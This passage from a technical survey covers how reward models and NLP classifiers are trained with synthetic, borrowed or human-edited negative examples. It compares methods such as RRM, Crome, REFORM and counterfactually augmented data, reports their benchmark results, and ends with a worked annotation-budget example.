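L = −ln σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)),

where r is the model's score. This is softmax with two options, so only the difference between the scores matters. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the model gives it an 88% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.13.

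Both responses in a comparison are usually on topic, because a person or model wrote them for that prompt, so relevance seldom decides between them. Length often does. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used 700,000 comparisons in which the chosen response was the longer one about 60% of the time. *RRM* calls length a context-free artifact, meaning a feature of the responses that can predict the choice regardless of the prompt. Other examples are bold type, bullet points, emojis and stock openings.

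Several tests suggest that reward models make too little use of the prompt. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that deleting the question from a reasoning problem generally changed the score less than deleting parts of the solution. This is weak evidence, because a solution often reveals the question. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They wrote two long versions of a good response, one of which drifted off topic. An ordinary reward model preferred the on-topic version only 50.0% of the time.

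*RMGAP* (2026) keeps the responses fixed and changes the prompt. It takes four responses in different styles and gives each one a prompt that makes it the best choice. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to teenagers at a safety workshop. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order every time. Three widely used reward models averaged between 65% and 70%.

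However, reward models do get some useful information from the prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction and measured the correlation between each prompt's average score and its average human rating. The correlation fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts, depending on the model, to between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction.

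### Borrowing responses from other prompts

RRM, which stands for robust reward model, makes new comparisons by recombining existing ones. It needs no new text and no new human judgements.

1. The program shuffles the training data twice, which gives each example two random partners. The three examples have six responses between them.
2. It keeps the first example's prompt and forms all 15 possible pairs of the six responses. One of these is the original pair.
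3. In eight of the new pairs, one response belongs to the prompt and the other does not. The program marks the one that belongs as the winner.
4. In the other six, neither response belongs to the prompt, and the program marks a tie, with a target probability of 50%.

In half of the eight new wins, the winner is a response that people originally rejected. Liu and colleagues assume that this response is still an acceptable answer to its own prompt, and so better than an answer to a different prompt.

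Suppose the data contain only two prompts, one asking why a bean plant turned pale and one asking how bees find flowers. Each has a long chosen response and a short rejected one. Before augmentation, the rule "pick the longer response" gives the right answer for both prompts. The table shows every pair of responses with both prompts.

| Responses compared | Winner for the bean prompt | Winner for the bee prompt |
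|---|---|---|
| Long bean, short bean | Long bean | Tie |
| Long bee, short bee | Tie | Long bee |
| Long bean, long bee | Long bean | Long bee |
| Long bean, short bee | Long bean | Short bee |
| Short bean, long bee | Short bean | Long bee |
| Short bean, short bee | Short bean | Short bee |

In the last four rows, the winning response changes with the prompt, so a model given only the responses can do no better than chance. Crossover balances multiple-choice questions in the same way.

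On the full data, the longer response wins half of the eight borrowed comparisons on average. If it wins 60% of the original comparisons, it wins (0.6 + 8 × 0.5)/9, or 51%, of all comparisons with a winner.

Most of the new comparisons are too easy to teach the model much, so Liu and colleagues filtered them. They trained an ordinary reward model on the original data and ran it on a random half of the new comparisons. They kept a comparison only if the model's probability was at least 0.2 away from the target. A tie, for example, stayed only if the model gave one response a 70% chance or more. About 1.7 million of the 4.9 million comparisons passed, and together with the originals they made a training set of 2.4 million.

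The filter also changes the relative lengths of chosen and rejected responses. If the first model favours long responses, many of its errors will be cases where it scored a long off-topic response above a short relevant one. Keeping those errors gives the second model extra examples in which the longer response is rejected. In the final training set, the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones.

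### What RRM improved

Liu and colleagues trained both reward models from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open language model. Their pairwise reward model reads both responses together and predicts which is better. They tested it on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a better and a worse response. Average accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. The largest gain was in the Chat Hard category, from 51.54% to 65.57%. Many items in that category pair a response that follows the instructions with a polished one that answers a slightly different request, so they resemble RRM's training comparisons. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in maths and code, where answers are objectively right or wrong.

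Two later studies retrained RRM for comparison. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained it on UltraFeedback, one of the datasets in the original mixture. Lu and colleagues trained it on a random tenth of the mixture. The table compares ordinary training with RRM for reward models based on the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Training data and type of reward model | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
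|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture, pairwise | 51.5 → 65.6 | 78.5 → 83.9 | 94.6 → 90.6 |
| UltraFeedback, pairwise | 63.6 → 71.1 | 77.5 → 74.7 | 85.9 → 87.3 |
| UltraFeedback, separate scores | 58.9 → 69.2 | 69.3 → 73.1 | 91.2 → 94.4 |
| Tenth of mixture, separate scores | 63.4 → 68.0 | 89.7 → 81.0 | 82.9 → 91.4 |

Counting their other base models, the three studies include ten comparisons. Chat Hard accuracy rose in all ten, by 2.4 to 14.0 points, but safety accuracy fell in four and reasoning accuracy in three.

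Liu and colleagues foresaw a safety risk. Even if people rejected a response because it was dangerous, RRM marks it as better than a harmless response to another prompt. It can also mark a safe and an unsafe response as tied when neither fits the prompt. They suggest removing such comparisons with a separate safety model. Lu and colleagues also had to change how ties work, because their model scores each response separately. They penalised the squared difference between the two scores, and this change may have contributed to their different results.

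A better reward model should also produce better language models. Liu and colleagues had Gemma write five responses to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained Gemma on these pairs. They then tested the trained model on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's responses with GPT-4's.

| Reward model used for training | Win rate, adjusted for length | Unadjusted win rate | Average length in characters |
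|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |

RRM raised the length-adjusted win rate by 19 points but the unadjusted one by 2, so most of the gain comes from the model doing about as well with much shorter responses. ODIN, an earlier method that corrects only for length, also achieved most of the length-adjusted gain, but its unadjusted win rate fell.

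The ties contributed little. Leaving them out lowered the adjusted win rate by 0.8 points but raised the overall score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, from 8.31 to 8.44 out of 10.

### Does the augmentation remove the artifact's effect?

Liu and colleagues present a proof that training on the augmented data leaves no causal link from the artifacts to the preference label. They first show that ordinary data can't always reveal whether such a link exists. If better responses were always longer, for instance, no amount of data would show whether people preferred quality or length. They then argue that a link would contradict the added comparisons, in which the same pair of responses gets different labels and the same winning response is paired with various losing ones.

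The argument is limited to how the labels depend on the responses, and the two are only approximately independent. Before filtering, each original pair appears once with its own prompt, where the chosen response wins, and twice with other prompts, where the pair is labeled a tie. A model that sees only the responses should therefore still give the chosen response a two-thirds probability of winning.

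A larger problem is that a reward model can fit the data without learning to use the whole prompt. In the bean and bee example, this rule gets all twelve labels right: choose the on-topic response if there is only one, call a tie if there are none, and choose the longer response if both are on topic. A reward model that learned this rule would use the prompt only to check the topic. In normal use, both responses are on topic, so it would still choose the longer one.

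The planted-phrase test is the most useful evidence on whether reward models learn such a rule. Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses and trained both reward models on the resulting data. In the original comparisons, a response with the phrase always wins. After augmentation, but before any filtering, it wins about 56% of the time, counting only comparisons that have a winner and in which just one response has the phrase.

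They then had Gemma write 8 or 64 responses to each test prompt, added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of them at random, and let each reward model pick the best. RRM picked responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did, and similar tests with an emoji gave the same result. All the candidates were responses to the same prompt, so RRM had reduced the artifact's influence even where checking the topic couldn't help. It could have fit the training data while still favouring the phrase whenever both responses were on topic. But a bonus limited to those cases may be harder to learn than a general one, which the augmented data penalise.

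### Changing one quality at a time

Srivastava and colleagues object that RRM's augmentation is coarse. An off-topic response, such as one about bees, is so easy to reject that the reward model learns nothing about accuracy or clarity from it. Random contexts in question answering are also too easy to reject.

The Crome method uses another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to make the negatives. Gemini lists the qualities that matter for a given question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites a good response to make it worse in one quality, or a poor response to make it better in one. In the bean example, it might keep a long, fluent explanation but attribute the pale leaves to cold. Both responses are then on topic and about equally long, so the better one can't be identified by checking topic or length.

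The rewritten response loses in some pairs and wins in others, which makes signs of rewriting a weaker clue to the label, as in SCENE. But a rewrite can also change other things by accident. Correcting an explanation may make it longer, for example, and the reward model could learn to prefer the length. Crome therefore reuses both the original and the rewritten pairs with an unrelated question and labels them as ties. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

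−½ [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)],

which is smallest when the scores are equal. As in RRM, the program keeps only the new comparisons that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

The table compares the methods on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. reWordBench contains RewardBench items altered in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. The last column shows ordinary accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons.

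| Reward model | RewardBench average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, ordinary | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 60.0 | 74.6 |
| Pairwise, RRM | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 64.7 | 75.2 |
| Pairwise, Crome | 87.8 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 72.7 | 74.0 |
| Separate scores, ordinary | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 | 61.5 | 74.6 |
| Separate scores, RRM | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 | 65.7 | 74.8 |
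| Separate scores, Crome | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 | 69.8 | 74.0 |

Crome had a higher RewardBench average than RRM in all six combinations of base model and reward-model type, by 1.1 to 5.5 points. Its largest and most consistent advantage was in safety, at 6.5 to 12.4 points, but RRM did better on Chat Hard in three of the six combinations. Off-topic negatives seem to help a reward model recognize a polished answer to the wrong request, and Crome has no comparisons in which an on-topic response beats an off-topic one.

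The comparison isn't entirely fair to RRM, which only rearranges existing data, while Crome also draws on Gemini's knowledge of good answers. When Srivastava and colleagues used a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, for the rewriting, Crome's lead over RRM in the pairwise setting fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. Crome's rewriting also takes several calls to a language model for each original example.

Ties mattered more for Crome than for RRM. Every version of Crome with some kind of tie did better than the version with rewrites alone. A likely reason is that RRM's borrowed comparisons already balance length and style between winners and losers, whereas Crome relies only on ties to counter accidental changes. Crome's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover these changes because it assumes that altering a quality never alters the style, although the paper acknowledges elsewhere that it can.

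*Learning to Prefer Reliably* (2026) limits accidental changes more strictly. It trains a model to judge descriptions of the emotions in a video, and makes each negative by inserting a single error into a description, such as a claim that the video contradicts. A program applies the edit and changes only the chosen words.

### Looking for errors outside the existing data

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, object to RRM for a different reason, arguing that recombining existing responses can't expose weaknesses to text unlike anything in the dataset. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model to search for its own errors. A language model trained to write good responses favours those of its likely next words that lower the reward. If the finished response scores below the rejected one, it is added to the training data as a preferred response. A second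 language model, trained on reversed preferences, produces bad responses with high scores in the same way.

In tests on responses with added padding, repetition, misspelling or capital letters, the reward models' accuracy fell less on average with REFORM than with RRM, though REFORM did slightly worse on capital letters. Accuracy on unaltered responses dropped by 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.7 on the other.

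REFORM also used far less data than RRM, with 46,790 comparisons against 340,296 on one dataset. But the RRM figure is exactly eight times the original data, which suggests that Pathmanathan and Huang left out RRM's error filter. Liu and colleagues' filtered set was only 3.4 times the size of the original.

Other methods add no comparisons. Lu and colleagues train a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the response, and use its error to measure how poorly the response reflects the prompt. Including this measure in the reward model's loss raised how often the model preferred the on-topic version from 50.0% to 64.2%. Overall RewardBench accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for their version of RRM and 83.2% for ordinary training. Safety accuracy fell slightly, since a proper refusal of a harmful request may reflect little of the prompt.

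In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the reward model's internal representation into two parts and calculate the reward from only one. A reversed training signal removes information about preferences from the other part, which is meant to hold features such as length. They report less sensitivity to length and flattery. But length helps predict preferences in the training data, so the method still somewhat favors keeping length information in the part that determines the reward. Adding comparisons in which the longer response loses would directly weaken the link between length and preference.

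### Replacing the prompt or the image

A program could also replace the prompt instead of the response, then train the model to score the response lower with the wrong prompt. This is closer to swapping a context in question answering, but it requires scores to be comparable across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the usual loss unchanged. A reward model that gives a response 3 points with the right prompt and 5 with a wrong one may therefore still rank the responses to each prompt correctly, because it may give higher scores to every response under the second prompt. RRM avoids this problem because it always compares two responses to the same prompt.

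The same problem arises for models that answer questions about images, which sometimes describe what is usual and not what the image shows. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains such a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats the response's score as

β ln[π(y | m, x) / π₀(y | m, x)] + β ln Z(m, x),

where m is the image, x the question and y the response. The probability π comes from the model in training and π₀ from the model it started as, and β is a positive constant. The term with Z is impractical to calculate, but it cancels when two responses share an image and a question.

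Several methods keep the response and replace the image, training the model to score the response higher with the original image. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* that the terms with Z then no longer cancel, and that these methods leave them out anyway. In their test, training only on comparisons between images gave average scores 0.6 to 2.0 points lower than ordinary DPO. Combining these with comparisons between responses, as mDPO does, gave scores 0.2 to 1.6 points higher than DPO alone, despite the flaw in the loss.

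Deng and colleagues avoid the flaw by showing the model both images at once and telling it which one to answer about. The two responses being compared then have identical inputs, so the unknown terms cancel again. The method scored 0.3 to 1.2 points above the best competing method.

Deng and colleagues also found that the replacement images were often too easy to reject. Earlier methods search for another image or generate one from a description, which can change the background and style as well as the relevant detail. Deng and colleagues instead edit one detail of the original image and rewrite the response to match, so each response is right for only one of the two images. A second model checks the edits and discards the failures. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of earlier methods,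 but uses several varied negative images for each example.

The edited images averaged 94.7 on a standard measure of similarity to the originals, compared with 72.9 for generated images. Switching to edited images improved all six training methods on both models tested, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points.

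## Synthetic negatives compared with negatives written by people

People can also write negatives, and those who understand the text can change the context so that a different answer becomes right, for example by putting a lamp in the cupboard. The new example counts against "cupboard" and in favour of "windowsill". Blanking and swapping can't make a different answer right in this way. Writing negatives by hand costs money, though, and the writers' habits affect the examples.

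### What the annotators do

For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues gave each online worker a whole Wikipedia article and asked for up to five unanswerable questions per paragraph. Workers also saw the existing answerable questions, so that theirs would look similar. They earned $10.50 an hour and spent about seven minutes on each paragraph, or $1.23 per paragraph. That is about 25 cents per question for a worker who wrote all five, and more for one who wrote fewer. The researchers dropped the questions of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer for an article, because these workers had often struggled with the task.

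A counterfactual edit changes an existing example just enough to change its label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had workers edit 2,440 film reviews to make positive ones negative and negative ones positive, with no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of three stars to eight. Workers also edited sentence pairs from SNLI. They changed the first sentence to fit each of the other two labels, and separately did the same with the second, which gave four new versions of each pair and 9,064 in all. In one pair, the second sentence states that a woman uses a tool. A worker edited the first sentence so that she reads about scissors instead of cutting something with them.

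Three other workers checked each edited pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The project cost $10,778, or about 94 cents per edit in the final datasets.

In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) call their human edits "natural perturbations". They started from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. Workers added or removed up to four words to reverse the answer, and kept trying until a trained RoBERTa model had little confidence in the right answer. Other workers then answered the new questions, and the researchers dropped those without a clear majority answer. This produced 17,323 questions in 4,064 groups, at 20 cents per question.

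Contrast sets use similar edits, but only for testing. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) themselves edited test examples from ten datasets, because they thought a dataset's creators understand its purpose better than hired workers do. One example asks how often a man named Tom drinks, with "every other night" as the proposed answer. The original passage describes him as an alcoholic, which makes the answer likely. The edited passage says he has very healthy habits. The question and proposed answer stay the same, so a model has to read the passage to notice the difference.

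They wrote 5,856 examples in total. Most took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand, but those for a grammar task took 15 minutes each.

### What training on human edits improves

The clearest gains are on film reviews. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy in the study by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton. Each row uses the same number of training reviews.

| Training data | Original film reviews | Edited film reviews | Amazon reviews | Twitter posts | Yelp reviews |
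|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| 1,700 originals and their edits | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

Training on the edits lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on ordinary film reviews and raised it by 3.6 to 5.1 points on text from other sources. The nine-point gain on edited reviews means less, because the model was trained on edits from the same project. When the edits were added to a larger set of 19,000 original reviews, the loss disappeared, and BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews was 93.2% with or without them.

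On sentence pairs, training with the edits made BERT much more responsive to the first sentence. After training on 8,300 original pairs, it got 77.8% of ordinary pairs right, but only 44.6% of pairs with an edited first sentence. After training on 8,300 pairs that included edits, it scored 73.5% and 64.6%. Training on 500,000 original pairs raised the score on edited first sentences to only 54.3%. The edits also made it harder to learn to predict the label from the second sentence alone. A simpler network that saw only the second sentence scored 60.2% on ordinary pairs after training on originals and 44.0% after training on the mixture. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.7%.

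The yes/no questions show a similar pattern. RoBERTa trained on BoolQ scored 86.1% on BoolQ's own test and 68.7% on the perturbed questions, while people scored about 89% on both. When Khashabi and colleagues added perturbed questions to the training data, RoBERTa scored 85.5% on the original test and 81.1% on the perturbed questions. Its accuracy also rose from 71.1% to 76.4% on BoolQ's contrast set, and from 70.3% to 78.8% on yes/no questions from another dataset, MultiRC. But this model had nearly twice as much training data, so some of the gain may come from the extra data alone.

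### Human negatives against synthetic ones

In 2018, negatives written by people were much harder to detect than automatic ones. The best model that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested had an F1 of 67.6 with human-written questions, compared with 83.0 with retrieved paragraphs and 89.6 with rule-edited questions. Wrong labels explain little of this difference. In a sample of 100 human-written negatives, 7% were answerable. About half the test questions were labeled unanswerable, so mislabeling 7% of them could lower F1 by about 3.5 points, but the smallest gap is 15.4 points.

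Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same kind of negative, so these scores measure how hard each kind is to detect, not how much a model learns from it. Fu and colleagues compared what models learn by training them on different negatives and giving them the same tests. Their synthetic negatives include retrieved or random pairs and SCENE's negatives, which a language model makes by rewriting questions.

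| Test | No negatives | Synthetic negatives | The dataset's own negatives | Own negatives and SCENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 45.7 | 71.8 | 83.2 | 83.4 |
| BoolQ-3L, accuracy | 38.9 | 78.1 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| RTE, accuracy | 52.7 | 67.9 | 79.8 | not reported |
| ACE-whQA, F1 | 45.6 | 73.1 | 62.3 (SQuAD 2.0's) | 70.1 |

Fu and colleagues summarise the first three rows by the share of the gap that the synthetic negatives close. On SQuAD 2.0, the synthetic negatives raise F1 by 26.1 points and the human-written negatives raise it by 37.5, so the share is 69.6%. It is 89.3% on BoolQ-3L and 56.1% on RTE.

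Only the SQuAD 2.0 figure directly compares synthetic negatives with questions that people wrote to be unanswerable. A program chose the passages for BoolQ-3L's negatives, and random pairs without SCENE close 88% of the gap on that dataset. On RTE, the model trained with the dataset's own negatives also had about twice as many original examples (2,490 against 1,249).

Models trained on human-written negatives also have an advantage on SQuAD 2.0, because the same process produced the training and test questions. ACE-whQA comes from a different collection, which removes that advantage, and models trained on synthetic negatives score 10.8 points higher there. Most of this lead doesn't depend on SCENE, because training with retrieved negatives alone gives a score of 71.4.

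The model trained on synthetic negatives leads entirely because it declines to answer more often. It recognised 84% of ACE-whQA's unanswerable questions, against 46% for the model trained on human negatives, but its F1 on answerable questions was lower, at 61.7 against 78.6. The overall score weights the two groups equally, so the human negatives would give the better result for a system in which more than about 70% of questions were answerable.

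Combining the two also lowers scores on answerable questions. Adding SCENE to the human negatives raised the overall ACE-whQA score from 62.3 to 70.1, but F1 on answerable questions fell from 78.6 to 56.9. On SQuAD 2.0, the combination scored 2.8 points higher on unanswerable questions and 2.4 lower on answerable ones, so the overall score hardly changed.

### Labels, coverage and habits

Human labels are more reliable than those of many programs, but not SCENE's. In SQuAD 2.0, 7% of the sampled negatives had an answer, compared with 5% for SCENE and 22% for the antonym and name swaps described earlier. SCENE's error rate is low because it leaves out negatives that are hard for its model. People can write a hard question and still label it correctly, though researchers usually have to pay other people to check.

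The two sources also produce different mixes of negatives. Fu and colleagues sorted both sets into the categories that Rajpurkar and colleagues had used. Questions that add a condition nothing in the paragraph meets make up 23% of SCENE's negatives and 4% of SQuAD 2.0's. People more often asked for a related fact that the paragraph omits. Such questions make up 24% of the human negatives and 10% of SCENE's. For example, one paragraph reports that a variant of the bacterium *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death, and the question asks who discovered *Y. pestis*.

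Blanking and swapping cover much less, because they change labels only from right to wrong, whereas counterfactual edits change them in both directions.

However, negatives written by people can also contain patterns that models detect. BERT could tell edited film reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the sentence pairs, no model did much better than always choosing the more common class. In pilot tests, Khashabi and colleagues noticed that workers used different strategies to change "yes" questions and "no" questions. The researchers split the work into two phases to make it easier, but a model might still learn to link each strategy to an answer.

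Guiding annotators with a model can introduce another bias. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues advise against it for contrast sets because the examples would reflect that particular model's weaknesses. Khashabi and colleagues used RoBERTa to guide annotators toward interesting questions, and then tested RoBERTa. Their gains on the contrast set are reassuring because experts wrote that set without a model's help.

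### When human edits fail to generalise

The results on film reviews do not carry over to every task. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa separately on three sets of SNLI pairs: 1,700 originals, the same originals plus their edited versions (8,300 pairs in total), and 8,300 ordinary pairs. On MultiNLI, the model trained with edited pairs did better than the one trained on the originals alone, but no better than the one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs.

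They attribute this partly to repetition among the edited examples. The data with edits contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data. The model trained with edits also did worse than the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone on a test that adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair. The added phrase doesn't change the label, but it includes a word that often marks contradictions.

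*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* gives a more general explanation. Suppose annotators change "eating" to "drinking" to create a contradiction. Every word they leave unchanged now appears once with each label, so the model learns to ignore it. This helps if the word is irrelevant, but the model also learns to ignore the number of children in the sentence, even though changing that number would matter too. The paper proves for a simple linear model that editing too small a part of the relevant evidence can be worse than editing nothing. In the bean example, if every annotator puts a lamp in the cupboard, a model can learn to look for lamps and miss the box over the plant on the windowsill.

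The experiments support this. RoBERTa was trained on 1,400 examples, either edits that only insert words or ordinary pairs. On insertion edits, it scored 79.3% after training on insertions and 74.9% after training on ordinary pairs. On edits that replace single words, it scored 67.8% after training on insertions and 75.2% after training on ordinary pairs. Human edits to SNLI improved accuracy on MultiNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. BERT scored slightly higher with the edits than without them (60.2% against 59.7%), but RoBERTa, the stronger model, scored lower (70.0% against 73.8%).

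In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that people do find the words that matter. They trained a simple classifier on film reviews in which they had replaced some words with random ones. Accuracy on Yelp reviews fell by about 29 points when they replaced the words that people had marked as the reason for the label, and rose by 1.5 when they replaced the other words. This pattern did not appear when they used a model's attention weights to select the words. BERT trained on human edits also beat BERT trained on automatic changes of sentiment, by 4.9 to 21.5 points on Amazon reviews. On sentence pairs, though, replacing the unmarked words also lowered accuracy on other datasets, by 2.3 to 5.5 points, so the evidence is weaker on the task where the edits had failed.

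Another response is to ask for more varied edits. In *An Investigation*, accuracy on MultiNLI rose as more kinds of edit were included, with the total fixed at 1,400 examples. A third is to change the training method. *PairCFR* (2024) uses a contrastive loss on originals and their edits, an approach similar to the instance bundles described earlier.

The last reply is that edits may cost less than new questions. Khashabi and colleagues also found that training on edits worked about as well as training on the same number of new questions on two of their three tests. But they priced a new question at 60 cents, three times the price of an edit. At those prices, they estimate that spending the same money on edits would raise accuracy by about ten points on the contrast set and five on MultiRC. The gains were still noticeable when an edit cost 60% as much as a new question. These tests are small,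 however, and five points on MultiRC is only 13 of its 260 questions. The 60 cents is also an assumption about typical pay, and Huang, Liu and Bowman cite evidence that workers take about as long to edit an example as to write one. The two studies therefore agree fairly well on how useful an edit is for training, and their main disagreement is about its cost.

### Negatives written by language models

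Language models can now make edits that once required a person. In 2020, Khashabi and colleagues tried an automatic paraphrasing system on their questions and got mostly trivial changes, such as "season four" for "season 4". Later models can change a text's meaning on request, and Crome uses one to edit responses for reward models.

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CoBA*, use a language model to rewrite text for classification in four steps.

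1. The language model breaks the text into short statements, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. "I love In-N-Out" becomes "I", "love" and "In-N-Out".
2. Several classifiers, trained on the original data, identify the words that most affect their predictions. If most classifiers rely on a word, the program treats it as essential to the label. If only a few do, it treats the word as a possible shortcut.
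3. The language model rewrites the statements with essential words to fit a different label. It leaves the statements with possible shortcuts alone, and the program shuffles the remaining statements and deletes a few.
4. The language model turns the statements back into ordinary text.

The suspected shortcut now appears with a new label, and the wording varies more than in a minimal edit. Jin and colleagues use several classifiers because a single one is a poor guide to which words matter. On long film reviews, four models' lists of the five most important words had a word in common less than 10% of the time. They report that their method gave better accuracy than earlier augmentation methods in most comparisons on sentiment and sentence-pair tasks.

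If most of the classifiers rely on the same shortcut, the vote will lead the program to treat it as essential, and the program may edit it away instead of pairing it with a new label. Word overlap between sentences is a likely example, since many models learn it. An engineer can add a shortcut to the list by hand, but only if they already know about it.

Evidence on whether machine edits can replace human ones is mixed. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022), a model made larger changes to film reviews, and its versions beat human edits in some settings. In *CREST* (2023), adding valid machine edits equal to 4% of a film-review dataset improved accuracy on every outside test more than human edits did. With edits equal to 85% of the dataset, accuracy on the outside tests began to fall. *SALAD* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to change the labels of sentences with no human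 check, and acknowledges that edits made or relabelled by people may work better.

Most of these results come from sentiment tasks, where human edits also do best. Whether an answer follows from a passage is harder to control. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes, but o3-mini still got about one change in eight wrong in the damaged maths problems of Shi and colleagues. Developers therefore still need people to check a sample.

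### A worked choice with $3,000

Suppose a team is building a system that must answer only from its documents. It has the documents but no questions, and $3,000 for annotation. The example assumes that:

- a new question with its answer costs 60 cents and an edit costs 20 cents, including checks, as Khashabi and colleagues estimate;
- a separate check of a label costs 15 cents, as Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid;
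- the team's own experts cost $40 an hour and need three minutes to edit a test example;
- computing comes out of another budget.

The team should build the test set first, because without it they can't tell whether any of the negatives work. At these rates, 500 expert edits take 25 hours and cost $1,000. The edits should include passages that make an unusual answer correct, and the original test questions should come from outside the training data. If the system scores about 80%, the standard error on 500 questions is 1.8 points, so the team can detect a large improvement but not a difference of a point or two.

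The team then sets aside $200 to check its synthetic negatives, enough for three people to check each of about 440 examples. A program can make the negatives from the new questions by retrieving similar passages that lack the answer and by rewriting questions with a language model.

That leaves $1,800 for training questions. If each group contains one new question and c − 1 edits of it, the number of groups is

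groups = budget / (price of a new question + (c − 1) × price of an edit).

The table compares new questions alone with groups of four.

| Price of an edit | New questions only | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 3,000 questions | 6,000 questions in 1,500 groups |
| 36 cents | 3,000 questions | 4,284 questions in 1,071 groups |
| 60 cents | 3,000 questions | 3,000 questions in 750 groups |

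At 20 cents, groups of four are better value because they give twice as many questions, though from half as many starting points. The annotators should focus on edits the program can't make, changing passages so that a different answer becomes right. They should also use many kinds of change and limit easy ones such as adding "not".

Editing a passage may take longer than editing a question, so the team should time the first hundred or so edits before committing the rest of the money. If an edit costs up to about 36 cents, edits are still the better choice according to the results of Khashabi and colleagues. If it costs close to 60 cents, the team would do better to buy 3,000 new questions for their variety, generate the training negatives with the program, and keep human edits for the test.
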